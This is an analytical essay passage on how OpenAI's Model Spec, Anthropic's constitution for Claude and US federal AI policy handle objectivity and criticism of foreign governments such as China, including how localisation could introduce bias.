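OpenAI's rules come fairly close to this division. The October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, tells them to answer factual questions from reliable evidence. On subjects with several viewpoints, they should give each view attention in proportion to its "acceptance and evidential support". They should usually avoid taking a stance on moral questions, but must clearly state that fundamental human-rights violations such as genocide and slavery are wrong.

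The rules on writing are more permissive. Models should generally help argue for any point on a spectrum of opinion. One approved example is an argument that Stalin was a good leader, which opens by acknowledging that his regime killed millions. The document also treats an evasive answer about the Tiananmen Square massacre as a violation.

When applied to foreign governments, these rules imply that a chatbot should describe Chinese censorship plainly, give a balanced answer on whether Xi is a good leader, and help a user argue against him. They are less clear about abuses such as mass detention, which many people would call a fundamental violation but which isn't among the document's examples.

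The document also tells models to avoid subjective terms on sensitive topics unless quoting or citing a source. A model might therefore report that Freedom House rates China Not Free, instead of calling China unfree in its own words. The reader can then see who made the judgement, but the answer still reflects any bias in the rating.

Bias could enter through local versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI's rules don't allow localisation to override the principle of objectivity, except where the law requires it. A government that wants milder answers about itself could pass such a law. The rule that no topic is off limits has a lower status, so localisation could override it even where no law requires it.

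OpenAI updated its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company reorganised it around five values, including honesty and human agency, and admits that its current models don't fully follow it. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), objectivity remains one of the firmer requirements. Users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one because it guesses they would like it. By that rule, a question about Beijing should not get a kinder answer just because it is asked in Chinese. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

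The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Should Empower People to Explore, Debate, and Create Without Arbitrary Restrictions* (2025) quotes an earlier version's instruction to apply "the same reasoning and standards across similar situations". This rule mainly concerns discrimination between people, so extending it to governments is an interpretation. Applying the same standards would also allow harsher criticism of a government with a worse record.

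According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society. The document gives this as a reason for following users' instructions even when others dislike the result. The same reasoning supports helping users criticise any government.

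Anthropic takes a similar position in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. It asks Claude to give balanced information on contested political questions and generally not to volunteer opinions on divisive ones, but to state plainly what the evidence clearly supports. Unlike OpenAI's document, the constitution includes criteria for judging whether power is legitimate, such as whether leaders gained it by a fair process and whether elections, courts and a free press can hold them to account. Freedom House and V-Dem use much the same criteria, so a model that followed the constitution would tend to agree with their ratings even if it had never seen a score. Someone who rejects the ratings' liberal idea of freedom would have the same objection to the constitution.

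The US government's main guidance, a July 2025 executive order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires the language models that federal agencies buy to follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The first favours accurate criticism of governments with bad records. The second bars developers from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, with some exceptions. The order's examples concern race, sex and diversity policies, and it leaves unclear whether calling a foreign government undemocratic is a fact or an ideological judgement.

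The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, from the same month, calls for the federal government to evaluate Chinese models for censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. It doesn't call for a similar check on whether American models repeat the US government's talking points.
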